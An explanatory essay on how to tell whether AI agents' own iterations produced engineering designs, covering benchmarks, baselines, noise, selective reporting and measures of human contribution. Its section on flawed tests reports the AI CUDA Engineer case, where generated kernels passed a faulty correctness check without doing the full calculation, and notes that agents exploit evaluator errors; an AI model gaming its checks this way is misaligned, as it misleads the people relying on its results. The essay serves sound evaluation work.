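# Can AI systems be shown to do iterative design work without supervision?

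## What does it mean for an AI system to design something unsupervised?

Engineering design turns a need into a description of an object precise enough that someone can build it. The work is iterative. An engineer drafts a solution, tests it by calculation, simulation or a physical prototype, revises it based on the result, and repeats the process until the design is good enough. Computers have carried out parts of this cycle for decades. In the last few years, developers have handed more of it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, by connecting them to simulators, compilers and other engineering tools. An *agent* here is a language model that uses such tools in a loop, reading the results and choosing its next step. Its *harness* is the software, prompts and rules that people build around the model to run it as an agent.

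An AI system designs something unsupervised if it takes a design task, proposes a solution, tests it, revises it over many rounds and decides when it has finished, all without human guidance. This requires that there be no *intervention*, meaning no human input between the start of a run and the choice of its final design. This sense of "unsupervised" is unrelated to the one in machine learning, which refers to training on data without labels. The definition doesn't count anything people do before the run starts, although in many projects that is when most of the thinking happens. Whether AI systems can do unsupervised design is also a separate question from whether anyone has shown that they can. A system might well have the ability even if human intervention can't be ruled out in any published run.

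### The design loop on one example

*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, includes a small example of the design loop. The task is to charge a lithium-ion cell as fast as possible without damaging it. A high current charges the cell quickly, but it also heats the cell, raises its voltage and ages it. It can also cause lithium plating, in which lithium settles as metal on an electrode's surface instead of entering the electrode. *Optimal fast charging of lithium ion batteries* (Tucker, Drummond and Duncan, 2024) calls plating the most significant constraint on fast-charging strategies.

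The loop begins with a *specification*, a written statement of what the design must do and the limits it must stay within. In this task, the design is a charging profile, which is a sequence of current stages and the charge levels at which the charger switches between them. The profile must reach the target charge quickly while keeping voltage, temperature, plating and long-term degradation within bounds.

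The model then modifies a cautious four-stage profile that the benchmark's contributors supplied, and submits the new version as code for its candidate design.

An *evaluator*, which is any simulator, test suite or measurement that scores a proposed design, then tests the candidate. Here it is a simplified model of the cell's chemistry, heat and ageing, which the agent cannot alter. It returns two numbers for the candidate in round *t*. The first, *v*ₜ, is 1 if the profile meets every hard limit and 0 otherwise. The second, *s*ₜ, is a score that combines charging time, degradation, peak temperature and a voltage term, and it is meaningful only when *v*ₜ = 1. A profile with *v*ₜ = 1 is a *feasible design*, however poor its score.

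Revision follows. The model sees the specification and some of the earlier candidates with their results, and writes another profile. A profile that breaks a limit uses up a round like any other. If *B* is the *evaluation budget* (the number of tests, or the time or money, that a run may spend), the outcome of the whole run is

*s*\* = max { *s*ₜ : 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *B* and *v*ₜ = 1 },

the best feasible score that any round produced. The starting profile counts as round 0, so a run cannot end below the point where it began.

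In the benchmark's case study, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, running in a harness called OpenEvolve, almost immediately replaced the four-stage charging profile with an aggressive six-stage one. The reason recorded in the logs is that the cell's voltage is well below its limit at low charge, so the early stages can use more current. The score rose from 71.28 to 120.80.

The last step is deciding when to stop, and Claude had no part in it in this run because people had fixed the budget at 100 rounds beforehand. Claude wrote the candidates within a setup that people had mostly built, and OpenEvolve determined which earlier attempts it saw.

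### Who takes which decision

In any design project, a person or a program has to decide what the goal is, what the designer may change, how to evaluate candidates, which candidate to try next, when to stop, and which result to keep. No system has automated all six decisions at once, and people who say "the computer designed it" usually mean that it made two or three of them.

The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (Martins and Ning, 2022) contrasts conventional design with an older kind of automation, the classical optimiser. In conventional design, engineers judge each version and change it using intuition and experience. A classical optimiser is an algorithm that searches for the lowest (or highest) value of a stated objective by changing given variables within given constraints. It takes over the middle of the process, generating each new candidate by rule, and a rigorous one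 stops when mathematical conditions guarantee that no nearby design is better.

Engineers must do the rest. They choose the objective, the variables and the constraints, then inspect the result and reformulate the problem, since the first formulation is unlikely to yield a practical design. Martins and Ning warn that an optimiser seldom offers a "push-button" solution and often requires more expertise than the traditional process. It tends to exploit any weakness in the formulation. If it is set to minimise a structure's weight with no lower bound on thickness, it will choose negative thicknesses because they give negative weight. A subtler failure is choosing the wrong objective. Martins and Ning point out that the lightest vehicle may cost too much to manufacture, in which case locating the minimum precisely does not help.

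When someone asks a chatbot for a battery fast-charging profile and it gives a one-shot answer, the model has more freedom than an optimiser, because it can choose the number of charging stages and the form of the whole solution. But it receives no test results, so it cannot use them to revise the design. Even an excellent answer is therefore no evidence about iterative design.

An agent combines the freedom of the one-shot answer with the feedback of the optimiser. The optimiser searches only the variables that people have defined for it. If they had defined four current levels and the switch points between them, it could not have produced a six-stage profile unless someone had first made the number of stages a variable. An agent reads the specification in words and can change the form of the solution by rewriting the code. If the harness permits, it can also write its own test or end the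 run.

| Decision | Classical optimiser | One-shot answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | People | People | People, as a rule; the agent may fill gaps |
| What may change | People, as a list of variables with bounds | The model, within the request | The agent, within limits that people set |
| The evaluator | People | None during the work | People, as a rule; the agent may add tests |
| The next candidate | The algorithm, by a fixed rule | There is none | The agent |
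| When to stop | The algorithm, by a criterion that people set | After the first answer | The agent, or a budget in the harness |
| Which result to keep | The algorithm proposes the best score; people review it | The only one | The agent, or a rule in the harness |

The entries with an "or" are difficult because two systems called agents may differ in which decisions the model made, and those decisions determine whether a system is unsupervised. Telling such systems apart requires the details of the harness. In the battery run, the model made proposals and a search procedure written by people did the rest, so the run is closer to the optimiser's column than the word "agent" suggests.

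### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that an AI system designed something without supervision may therefore mean any of the following, each of which includes the one before it.

1. The system improves a design inside a loop that people built. They supply the specification, the evaluator, the budget and usually a starting point. The system supplies candidates.
2. The system also chooses the structure of the search and when to end it. It settles whether to refine one idea or start afresh, how to divide the budget, and at what point another round is no longer worth its cost.
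3. The system also sets up its own tests and turns a vague need into a specification.

The battery run supports claim 1 and has no bearing on the other two, but it does show why claim 2 needs to be separate. Under ShinkaEvolve, a harness that proceeds by smaller changes, runs on the same task spent their whole budget adjusting the switch points of the original profile and reached only 87.58. Under a third harness, ABMCTS, Claude reached 113.53. These are individual runs, and luck may account for part of the gap. But if the structure of the search can make a difference this large, whoever picked the harness contributed to the result, even though they did not intervene by the definition above. Claim 2 holds only where the system chooses the harness itself.

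Changes to the structure of the design are easily confused with changes to the structure of the search. Going from four charging stages to six is a large change to the design, but it falls under claim 1. To meet claim 2, the model would have had to change how it searched, for example by noticing that small adjustments no longer helped and using twenty of the remaining rounds for a fresh start. Real systems will not always fit just one claim. An agent that decides when to stop, within a search procedure that people wrote, meets claim 1 and half of claim 2, so a description of it should name the decision it made.

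Claim 3 includes work done before the loop begins. Martins and Ning observe that the first written description of a design problem is "often vague", and that engineers must then gather data on what the product has to do, find a method of analysis and learn its limitations. In the battery case, the vague need might be a customer's complaint that a tool takes too long to charge. Someone has to find out how much ageing the customer will accept over how many years, and judge whether a simplified model of the cell can be trusted at high currents or a real cell must be tested. The benchmark's contributors did all of that before the AI model received the task.

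The stronger claims are also harder to prove. Under claim 1, the system cannot alter the fixed evaluator, so a higher score means a better design, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. A system that writes its own tests or specification can make them too easy to satisfy. Claim 3 therefore needs an *independent check*, a test of the finished design that the agent could neither see nor use during the run. It also needs a person to judge whether the specification met the original need, since no simulator is available for that.

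### From an evolved antenna to agents

Automated design produced working hardware before language models existed. In the early 2000s, NASA was preparing Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three miniature satellites that each needed antennas to communicate with a ground station. Lohn, Linden and colleagues designed one of these antennas with genetic algorithms (*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, 2003). A genetic algorithm keeps a population of designs, scores each one, and forms the next generation by recombining and randomly altering the better ones.

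The mission required an antenna less than 15.24 cm wide and high and lighter than 165 g, with adequate gain (signal strength in a given direction) over a wide band of angles and little reflected signal at two frequencies. Drawing on past experience, the engineers fixed the basic shape as four identical wire arms, each turned 90° from its neighbour, so the algorithm had to evolve only one arm. They also chose the electromagnetic simulator. For the algorithm whose arms could branch, they wrote a fitness function that multiplied together penalties for reflected signal, shortfalls in gain and the number of directions with too little gain. To allow for imperfect manufacture, they had the program score each of these designs several times, with small random errors in its angles and wire thicknesses, and keep the worst score. They set each run to stop after 100 generations, or after 40 without progress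 in the best score, or after 10 without progress in the average.

The algorithms contributed the shape of the arm, an odd, crooked form that Lohn and colleagues thought expert designers would be unlikely to produce. The team built the best antenna from each of two algorithms. They reported that the branching antenna met all the performance requirements in a test chamber, although its measured reflection was slightly above the limit, which they attributed to the test equipment. They estimated that reaching the first prototype took three person-months of work, compared with five for the antenna that the mission's contractor designed by hand.

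Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, state that both evolved antennas outperformed the contractor's. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the contractor had aimed at a different gain pattern. The mission's managers preferred that pattern and accepted a departure from the strict requirements to get it.

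Then the satellites' planned orbit changed, and the antenna requirements changed with it. The first antennas were already in flight-qualification testing, according to a NASA document, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The team adjusted the fitness function and evolved a new set in less than a month. One of the new designs flew on all three satellites, which NASA launched on 22 March 2006. Hornby and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The quick redesign is a point in the method's favor, but people learned of the new orbit and rewrote the goal before the algorithm searched again. If a genetic algorithm counts as an AI system, claim 1 was true of a flown component twenty years ago.

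Chip design developed in the same way on a larger scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (2026), the main vendors of chip-design software added machine-learning optimisers to their tools in the early 2020s. These tools took an existing design, constraints and targets, and tried many ways of placing and wiring the design's parts. Google's AlphaChip did similar work on the floorplans of the company's own AI processors. Engineers still configured each tool, read its output and chose what to try next.

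Language models were first used in such searches to generate candidates. *Frontier-Eng* traces this approach from FunSearch (2024), which produced new mathematical constructions by having a model write programs and an evaluator score them, to AlphaEvolve (2025), which extended the method to a wider range of algorithms. People still designed the search procedure in both systems. Agents go further when the model itself operates the tools. Tom's Hardware describes chip-design agents that run several programs in sequence, analyse the results, modify the design and run the programs again until they reach specified targets.

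Architect Labs has made the boldest recent assertion of this kind. In August 2026 the company presented Redwood, an AI accelerator chip that it says AI developed almost entirely. It says its system generated the logic, verified it and wrote the firmware, all in under two weeks. Redwood has not yet reached *tape-out*, the point at which a company sends a finished chip layout to be manufactured, and for now it runs on a reprogrammable chip. Two human architects wrote its specification. Even by the company's own account, then, Redwood falls short of claim 3, and whether it reaches claim 2 depends on who structured the search and who decided the design was finished.

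## What would show that the AI system's own iterations produced the result?

Even if Redwood turns out to be an excellent chip, and the logs show that nobody intervened while the system designed it, the system's iterations could have contributed little to the result. The model may have reproduced a good design from its training data, or found one by luck among many tries. Its changes may not have depended on its test results. The problem may have been so easy that any search would have solved it. The improvement may be smaller than the test's error, the run may be the one success among many unreported failures, or the test itself may be wrong.

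Each of these rival explanations has a matching control, an experiment that repeats the work with one part removed or replaced. For example, if the result is just as good without the agent's revisions, the revisions cannot explain its quality.

### Luck and recall

The simplest control is to ask the same model for a single design, with the same specification and starting point but no test results. If that design is as good as the final one, the later rounds added nothing, and memory or general engineering knowledge is enough to explain the result.

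A one-shot answer is a weak opponent, however, because an agent that tests twenty designs has twenty chances to be lucky. If one independent attempt reaches the target with probability *p*, the best of *n* attempts reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 20 this comes to 64%, so a model that nearly always fails on one attempt will usually succeed at least once in twenty, even if it learns nothing from earlier attempts. The stronger control, best-of-*n*, accounts for this by drawing *n* independent designs from the model, scoring them all with the same evaluator and keeping the best. Only what the agent achieves beyond that can be due to its iterations.

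*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests ShinkaEvolve against this control on nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method could spend $20 on Gemini 2.5 models. Best-of-*n* matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. ShinkaEvolve led on the other five, though sometimes by very little (0.3810 against 0.3811 on a problem where lower is better). The experiments were expensive, so ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and a repeat might well change the count.

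Gideoni and colleagues also tried a simple form of iteration. Their procedure generates a batch of programs, gives the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, prompts it for a new batch, and repeats this for a few generations. The selection does not favour programs with better scores. This procedure beat best-of-*n* on four problems, lost on two and tied on three, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. On these problems, iteration seems to help somewhat, but elaborate rules for choosing which attempts to build on do not clearly help more.

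*Frontier-Eng* reports a comparison that is more favorable to iteration. On ten of its tasks, the model GPT-OSS-120B was given 256 tests, used either in one long chain of revisions or in several shorter, independent chains. With scores scaled so that the best setting on each task counts as 1, the single chain averaged 1.00, and 2, 4, 8 and 16 chains averaged 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91. Each of the 16 chains still had 16 steps, so the experiment only compares more iteration with less. It does not include a condition without iteration, which is the case that matters most here.

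For computer code, the evidence favours independent attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review that re-ran techniques for improving the code that language models write, compared five of them with best-of-*n* at an equal budget of four. Across 120 comparisons, covering eight measures of quality and security on three models, the techniques were better in 9 and worse in 48. Anyone who reports that an elaborate procedure improved a design, but did not run best-of-*n*, has left out a baseline that often does better.

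The budgets must also be equal in the resource that matters, which may be money, time or the number of tests. Iteration makes prompts longer, so each design costs more to generate, and it takes more time because later designs must wait for the results of earlier ones. The two simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. When each test requires a long simulation or a laboratory experiment, it is usually fairest to give every method the same number of tests.

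Both sides of the comparison also need the same instructions. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, and with that prompt the system reached its best published result in all three runs. With a prompt that omitted most of the hints, it did so in one of three. If only one side gets such hints, any difference in results may come from the hints.

Neither control excludes recall completely, since a model can remember a published design in round ten as easily as in round one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing problems whose best solutions appeared after the model's training data ends, or by changing the requirements so that the known answer no longer fits. NASA's antenna team faced new requirements when the satellites' orbit changed, and a design remembered from the first round of work would not have helped.

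### Ignored feedback

An agent may run a hundred tests and ignore the results. Its designs would then come from prior knowledge, and the evaluator would only pick the best. To check, an experimenter can replay the run with the test results shuffled, so that each result is attached to the wrong design or the wrong part of the design. The agent is using the results if its next changes follow the shuffled ones, and probably isn't if it makes the same changes as before.

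Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, applied this control to an agent that chooses which genes to switch off in a cell to produce a particular effect. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and a gene counted as a hit if its effect was strong enough. The results came from existing datasets. In the control, each gene was assigned another gene's result, which kept the overall spread of results realistic but removed the link between gene and outcome.

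With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the agent averaged 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones on one dataset, 78.8 and 79.4 on another, and 51.8 and 57.6 on a third. The model's prior knowledge of biology was evidently enough for the agent to choose well from the start, but Gupta and colleagues detected no benefit from the experimental results.

That finding now looks specific to the models of its time. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), also on gene screens, reports that every language model in its comparison did worse when the labels marking hits were missing. Removing the results differs slightly from shuffling them, though, because removal measures how much the agent gains from having results, while shuffling also tests whether false ones mislead it. A capable agent might notice that shuffled results make no sense and fall back on what it already knows, in which case its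 score would hardly change even though it reads every result.

For this reason, it is better to look at the agent's next move than at its final score alone. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) did this for a stent (a small tube that holds a blood vessel open) by shuffling the results given to the agent. They exchanged results only between features of the same kind, so that the false data looked plausible, and settled on their measures before seeing any of the new designs. The agent's predictions of where the strain would be highest mostly followed the shuffled numbers. The new designs did not have to be simulated, so this control takes less computation than many others.

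An AI system can use feedback without benefiting from it. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, separated the two in a study of software that predicts how mutations affect a protein. Over six rounds of 96 measurements, a language model adjusted the predictor's settings and chose which mutants to measure next. The study replayed this process on 36 existing datasets and judged each predictor on mutants that the model had never seen. It included two controls that other studies could copy. One replaced the model's edits with random edits of similar size. The other let the model make a single recommendation in the first round, after which the predictor only retrained on the new data.

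The full agent was not detectably better at ranking the unseen mutants than the random edits or the single recommendation. When the measurements were chosen at random and the model controlled only the settings, its edits improved the ranking over no edits in 31 of the 36 datasets. The model's proposals were useful in that narrower role, but there was no sign that revising them over repeated rounds helped.

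Zeng and Luo do not conclude that repeated feedback is worthless. They had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.02 on their scale as negligible, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the agent and random edits ran from −0.034 to +0.018, which does not rule out a larger difference. They also did not test a single recommendation in the setting where the model's edits had helped. An agent that fails such a control may still have the ability, but the test provides no evidence of it.

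### Easy problems

A large improvement may only mean that the starting point was poor. One *Frontier-Eng* task asks for a policy that lowers a data centre's carbon emissions and water use. The starting policy never postpones work, cools only enough to prevent a shutdown and never uses the battery. *Frontier-Eng* acknowledges that almost any sensible rule improves on this policy, so beating it is weak evidence of design skill.

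Running a classical optimiser on the same budget gives a better idea of how hard the problem is. Gupta and colleagues ran two such methods, which fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next candidates. The better method found more hits than agents built on two small open models in nine of ten comparisons. Random search is also worth running, because if it reaches the target, the problem required no intelligence. Starostina and colleagues found that, on a small problem with four variables, random search made no progress but a good classical optimiser was competitive with the language models.

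The comparison is harder to make when there are more design variables than tests in the budget. Many classical optimisers then cannot search the full space, so a person must first reduce the problem to a handful of variables, and the result depends partly on how well that person chose them.

People can also make a problem easy by the way they state it. On one of their nine problems, Gideoni and colleagues found that every method, simple or complex, lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then restated the problem in a form that was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. Most of the improvement came from restating the problem, but someone who saw only the final number would have credited the search.

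A skilled person is the most informative comparison and the hardest to arrange. The person should do this kind of work for a living, have the same specification and number of tests as the system, and aim at the same target. NASA's evolved antennas were compared with the contractor's, but the two were not designed for the same target.

A contest against an expert measures how good the agent is, not whether its iterations produced the result. An agent could lose badly even if everything it achieved came from its own revisions.

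### Noise

A design rarely gets exactly the same score twice. A program's running time varies, laboratory measurements scatter, and even a deterministic simulator can give a slightly different result when it divides the same shape into a new mesh. Experimenters can rebuild and retest one design several times to find the smallest meaningful difference in score. If the scores have a standard deviation σ, the difference between the scores of two equally good designs has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and a common rule is to ignore differences smaller than twice that, or about 2.8σ. Starostina and colleagues used this rule and ignored differences below 2.5% of their original design's score.

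Noise does more damage in a long search than in a single comparison, because the search keeps the luckiest result. If an agent tests 100 equally good designs and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best-scoring design will look about 2.5σ better than it is. The best-so-far curve, which plots the best feasible score against the budget spent, will also rise because it cannot fall, so a rising curve doesn't prove progress. The winning design needs to be tested again, and the new score is the one to report.

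Gideoni and colleagues found this mistake in searches for a scaffold, a small program that arranges several calls to a language model, to solve competition mathematics problems. When they evaluated each scaffold three times, best-of-*n* seemed to have found a better one than ShinkaEvolve. When they evaluated the scaffolds ten times, this advantage disappeared, and the probability that ShinkaEvolve's was better was 0.49. In the three-evaluation comparison, all the scaffolds found by automated search also did worse on the test problems than a very simple one written by people, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

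### Few runs and missing runs

Retesting a design measures only the noise in the test. The agent also varies, and a second run from the same start may take a completely different path, so one run shows very little about a model. *Frontier-Eng* ran GPT-5.4 again on all 47 tasks, and its average rank among nine models improved from 5.68 to 3.54, which moved it from the lower part of the table to first place.

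How little can be calculated. Let *q* be the agent's true success rate on a task, where success means reaching a threshold set beforehand. If it succeeds in all of *n* runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on *q* is the value that satisfies *q*ⁿ = 0.05, or

*q* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

The lower bound on an agent's success rate is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of achieving at least as many successes as were recorded, whether or not the record includes failures. An agent with a success rate below this bound would do that well less than 5% of the time.

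| Successes | Runs | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 37% |
| 9 | 10 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |

A single successful run shows that the agent can reach the threshold, provided that the other controls hold. It gives almost no evidence about whether the agent would do so again, because an agent that fails nineteen times in twenty could also succeed in one run. Even ten successes in ten runs on one task would not show that the agent can succeed on others.

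The same counting applies to the comparison with best-of-*n*. Suppose an experimenter runs the agent and the control three times each, at full budget, and every agent run beats every control run. If the two methods were equally good, every ordering of the six results would be equally likely, and the agent runs would take the top three places one time in twenty. Three runs of each is the smallest balanced comparison that can reach the customary 5% significance level, and it does so only if the two sets of results don't overlap.

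These figures hold only if the team reports every run. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a team that makes twenty attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as for best-of-*n*. If only one run succeeds and the team publishes only that run, readers see one success in one run, which gives a lower bound of 5% on the success rate. Reporting all twenty runs would lower that bound to about 0.3%.

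Researchers can avoid selective reporting by recording the number of runs, the budget and the criterion for success before the first run, then listing every run afterwards, including those that crashed or ran out of money. Selection can also take subtler forms. *Frontier-Eng* ranks GPT-5.4 by its second run instead of its first. The paper discloses this, but readers still cannot tell how far the other eight models would have moved with a second run.

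Zeng and Luo disclose that they chose their main way of splitting the data after a pilot on four datasets, redesigned one of the comparison methods after seeing partial results, and discarded an earlier set of runs because of an error in the random numbers. None of this is necessarily improper, and readers who know about it can take it into account.

### A flawed test

Every control described so far relies on the evaluator. If the evaluator is wrong, an agent that iterates well will find and exploit the error, and will therefore beat best-of-*n* by a wide margin. Two well-known disputes show how this happens.

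In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly revise kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics processors. The company reported large speed-ups, but outside programmers could not reproduce some of them and traced the problem to the evaluation code. A fault in that code let certain kernels pass the correctness check without doing the full calculation, which made them faster. Sakana AI acknowledged the fault and revised its claims. The system did iterate on its feedback, but because that feedback was faulty, the original speed-ups can no longer be used as evidence of what the system could do.

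The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, is a less clear-cut case. It ran a closed loop, though it was not built around a language-model agent. Software proposed recipes for inorganic compounds, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software analysed each product by X-ray diffraction and used the result to choose the next recipe. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in under three weeks.

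Other chemists re-examined the data and argued in a published critique that the automated analysis of many of the diffraction patterns was wrong, that many of the products were probably compounds already known in a less ordered form, and that the work had not established any new material. In their reply, the developers defended the laboratory's success in making its targets but accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better than the software had. The claim of discovery remained in dispute. The critics objected mainly to how the products had been identified, and did not deny that robots could carry out the syntheses.

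In both cases the same instrument was used to guide the search and to judge that it had succeeded. Protecting that instrument from tampering is useful but not enough. *Frontier-Eng* makes its evaluators read-only and takes scores from the evaluator's own logs, so an agent cannot edit the test or report its own result. The agent can still find a design that scores well only because the simulator is wrong about it. Classical optimisers do this too. Starostina and colleagues used an industrial optimiser to reshape a hole in a plate and lower the peak stress, and it produced a step in the hole's edge that its coarse mesh could not resolve. The calculated peak stress was 95.5 megapascals on that mesh and 109.4 on a finer one.

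Best-of-*n* has the same weakness, because drawing more candidates creates more chances for a bad one to score well on a flawed test. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, one model's code-efficiency score fell from 80.8 to 73.7 as the budget grew beyond four candidates.

The result therefore needs an independent check, whatever the other controls show. The check should be hidden from the agent and should not be prone to the same errors as the evaluator. A second simulator with the same simplified physics would have the same errors as the first, whereas a more detailed model, a physical measurement or an expert's analysis of the raw data might not. The check works only once, because if the team sends a failed design back to the agent and checks the next one in the same way, the check becomes part of the design loop.

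### A checklist

The following list applies to the claim that an agent's own iterations produced a result. It assumes there is a record of human input during the run, because without one nobody can tell whose iterations they were.

| Control | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with one-shot answers and best-of-*n*, using the same budget, prompt and evaluator | Luck and most recall | Necessary |
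| Repeat both the agent's run and the control, at least three times each | A lucky run | Necessary |
| Retest the winning design and measure the noise | A difference too small to count | Necessary |
| Set the success criterion beforehand and report all runs | Selection | Necessary |
| Put the final design through an independent check | A flawed test | Necessary |
| Replay the run with shuffled results | Ignored feedback | Strengthens the case |
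| Run a classical optimiser and random search on the same budget | An easy problem | Strengthens the case |
| Give a skilled person the same task and budget | An easy problem | Strengthens the case |
| Change the requirements so that known answers no longer fit | Recall late in the run | Strengthens the case |

The shuffled replay is in the lower half because an agent that reliably beats best-of-*n* has already shown that its rounds mattered. The replay helps to explain how they mattered, and it becomes necessary if someone claims that the agent learns from its tests. When full runs are too expensive to repeat, it may be the best evidence available, though it cannot show that the changes it reveals were improvements. The comparisons with other optimisers and with people help to show whether the result is impressive, since an agent may have solved a problem through its own iterations even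 if the problem was easy.

One objection is that human engineers don't have to meet these standards. Nobody asks a bridge designer to compare her final design with the best of twenty independent first drafts, or to repeat the design process with her test results shuffled.

Part of the answer is that engineers do have to meet the requirement on the list that matters most for safety. Other people check their calculations, and prototypes go through tests the designer does not control, as NASA's antennas did. Someone who only wants to use a design can hold an AI system to the same standard and ignore most of the list, because a stent is no worse if the model got it right on the first attempt.

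The remaining items concern what caused the result, which people rarely dispute when the designer is human. An engineer has a record of many projects under different conditions, and colleagues have seen her change her mind when a test failed. But if a firm claimed that a new method made its engineers better at revising their designs, a sceptical client would still ask for a comparison group.

Unlike an engineer, an AI agent can attempt the same project twenty times from the same state of knowledge. A company can do this in an afternoon and show only the best attempt, and nobody outside will know unless it reports all of its runs.

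## How can the human contribution be measured?

A person who picks the best of twenty finished runs has contributed to the result, even if nobody intervened during the runs. The person who wrote the simulator before the first run also contributed.

Before a run, people write the specification, build the harness and the evaluator, choose the tools and usually supply a starting design. During the run, they may give hints, restart a stuck agent or repair a broken file. Afterwards, they choose which run to present and often correct the output. The phrase "no human intervention" normally covers only the run itself, so it can be true of a project in which people did most of the work.

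In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that drafts a mathematical proof, then checks and revises it until its own checking component approves the proof or the agent reaches a preset number of attempts. They report that Aletheia, without human intervention, found a general way to calculate eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry.

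The researchers also report what people did before and after Aletheia's work. Mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights but could not find a general formula. They gave the problem to Aletheia because an earlier model had just solved a special case. This success was part of a wider effort on research-level problems, and the AI systems made no progress by themselves on most of them. People also wrote the final paper, on the principle that only humans can be accountable for its contents.

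People who repeat the claim tend to leave out these details. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits Aletheia with the entire research process, "from problem understanding and theory construction to final calculations". A reader would not guess from this that mathematicians had found the question and had reason to think an AI system could answer it.

### Counts, hours and logs

The simplest measure is the number of interventions, but it counts "carry on" and "use a hollow section instead of a solid one" equally. It also depends on where a run begins. If an engineer stops a failing agent, adds a sentence to the specification and starts a new run, that run has no interventions because her correction counts as preparation. The count therefore needs to cover the whole project, including abandoned runs.

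Human hours are harder to hide in this way. If *R* is the time people spend on things they can reuse, such as a simulator, *S* is the time they spend on one particular design, and *N* designs share the reusable part, then each design costs

*h* = *R*/*N* + *S*

hours of human work. The figure means little until someone compares it with the hours that a conventional project would need for the same target. By that standard the NASA team's estimate for its evolved antenna, a saving of 40%, is only rough, because the contractor had a different target.

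Hours worked are a poor measure of human influence, because an expert can write a decisive hint in a minute. A better measure is to remove a human input, repeat the run and see how much the result changes. ShinkaEvolve, for example, reached its best circle-packing result less often without most of the expert hints in its prompt. This method is expensive, and some inputs cannot be removed because there would be no task without them.

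When logs are published, outsiders can count the human interventions themselves. Feng, Trinh and colleagues released Aletheia's prompts and outputs, and they took particular care with FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. They pasted in the problem statements unchanged and passed the answers through a filtering prompt fixed in advance. The filtered text was ready to typeset, so nobody had to reformat it by hand.

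Even so, a log of each run would miss one human contribution. The team ran Aletheia twice, with different base models, and experts graded the answers. By majority opinion, the first run solved four problems and the second solved five. The headline result of six counts the better answer to each problem. No one altered a proof, but reaching six required experts who could tell which of two answers was right.

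OpenAI also attempted FirstProof. According to Feng, Trinh and colleagues, experts regard five of its solutions as correct, and the company acknowledged giving human guidance but did not disclose what it was. Without a record of that guidance, the scores of six and five can't be compared as measures of what the systems did alone.

### The AI ratio

John Koza, the computer scientist who developed genetic programming, wanted a measure that would set the human contribution against the result. Genetic programming applies the evolutionary method behind NASA's antenna to computer programs, including programs that build circuits. His *AI ratio*, or artificial-to-intelligence ratio, is

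AI ratio = what the automated method delivers ÷ the intelligence that people supply to apply it to the problem.

A high A/I ratio means that people got back a lot for little input. Koza's *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (2000) lists "high A/I ratio" among its keywords, and he meant the same thing when he called his results "high-return".

Koza assessed the ratio's numerator using eight criteria for a result that competes with human work. One is that the result equals or improves on a patented invention, and another is that it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty. In *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, Koza (2004) listed 37 results that he thought qualified, ending with NASA's antenna.

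The bottom half is more difficult. Popular Science (2006) told its readers that Koza's system solved complex engineering problems with "virtually no human guidance". Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, are more exact. They say there is usually no discretionary human intervention during a run, except that a person may judge when to end it. But before the run a person must specify five things:

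- the inputs and constants that a program may use;
- the functions that it may combine;
- the fitness measure, which scores each candidate;
- the settings of the run, such as the population size;
- the rule for ending the run and choosing its result.

One of Koza's own problems shows how much these steps can involve. The goal was an electrical filter that passes signals below 1,000 hertz and blocks those above 2,000. People decided that the circuit would consist of inductors and capacitors. They supplied a standard circuit simulator and a fixed test circuit with two wires that the program could modify. Their fitness measure compared the output with the target at 101 frequencies and penalised unacceptable deviations much more heavily than acceptable ones. Genetic programming then produced a ladder-shaped circuit that, by Koza's account, infringes a patent issued to George Campbell of American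 Telephone and Telegraph in 1917.

The output is impressive, but nobody can say how many units of intelligence went into the list of components or the penalty weights, so the ratio has no numerical value. Koza and Poli would reply that choosing the ingredients is usually straightforward, and that the same ones also work for amplifiers and many other circuits. That is a fair point, and it is why *R* is divided by *N* above. But this division also makes the ratio rise with every new circuit someone designs, even though the method hasn't changed.

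The ratio is harder to interpret for language models. Koza's method began with random circuits and had no store of engineering knowledge, whereas a language model may have been trained on Campbell's patent. The definition counts only the intelligence that people supply for the particular problem, so it leaves out what the model learned in training. Two systems with the same ratio may therefore differ greatly in how much they found for themselves.

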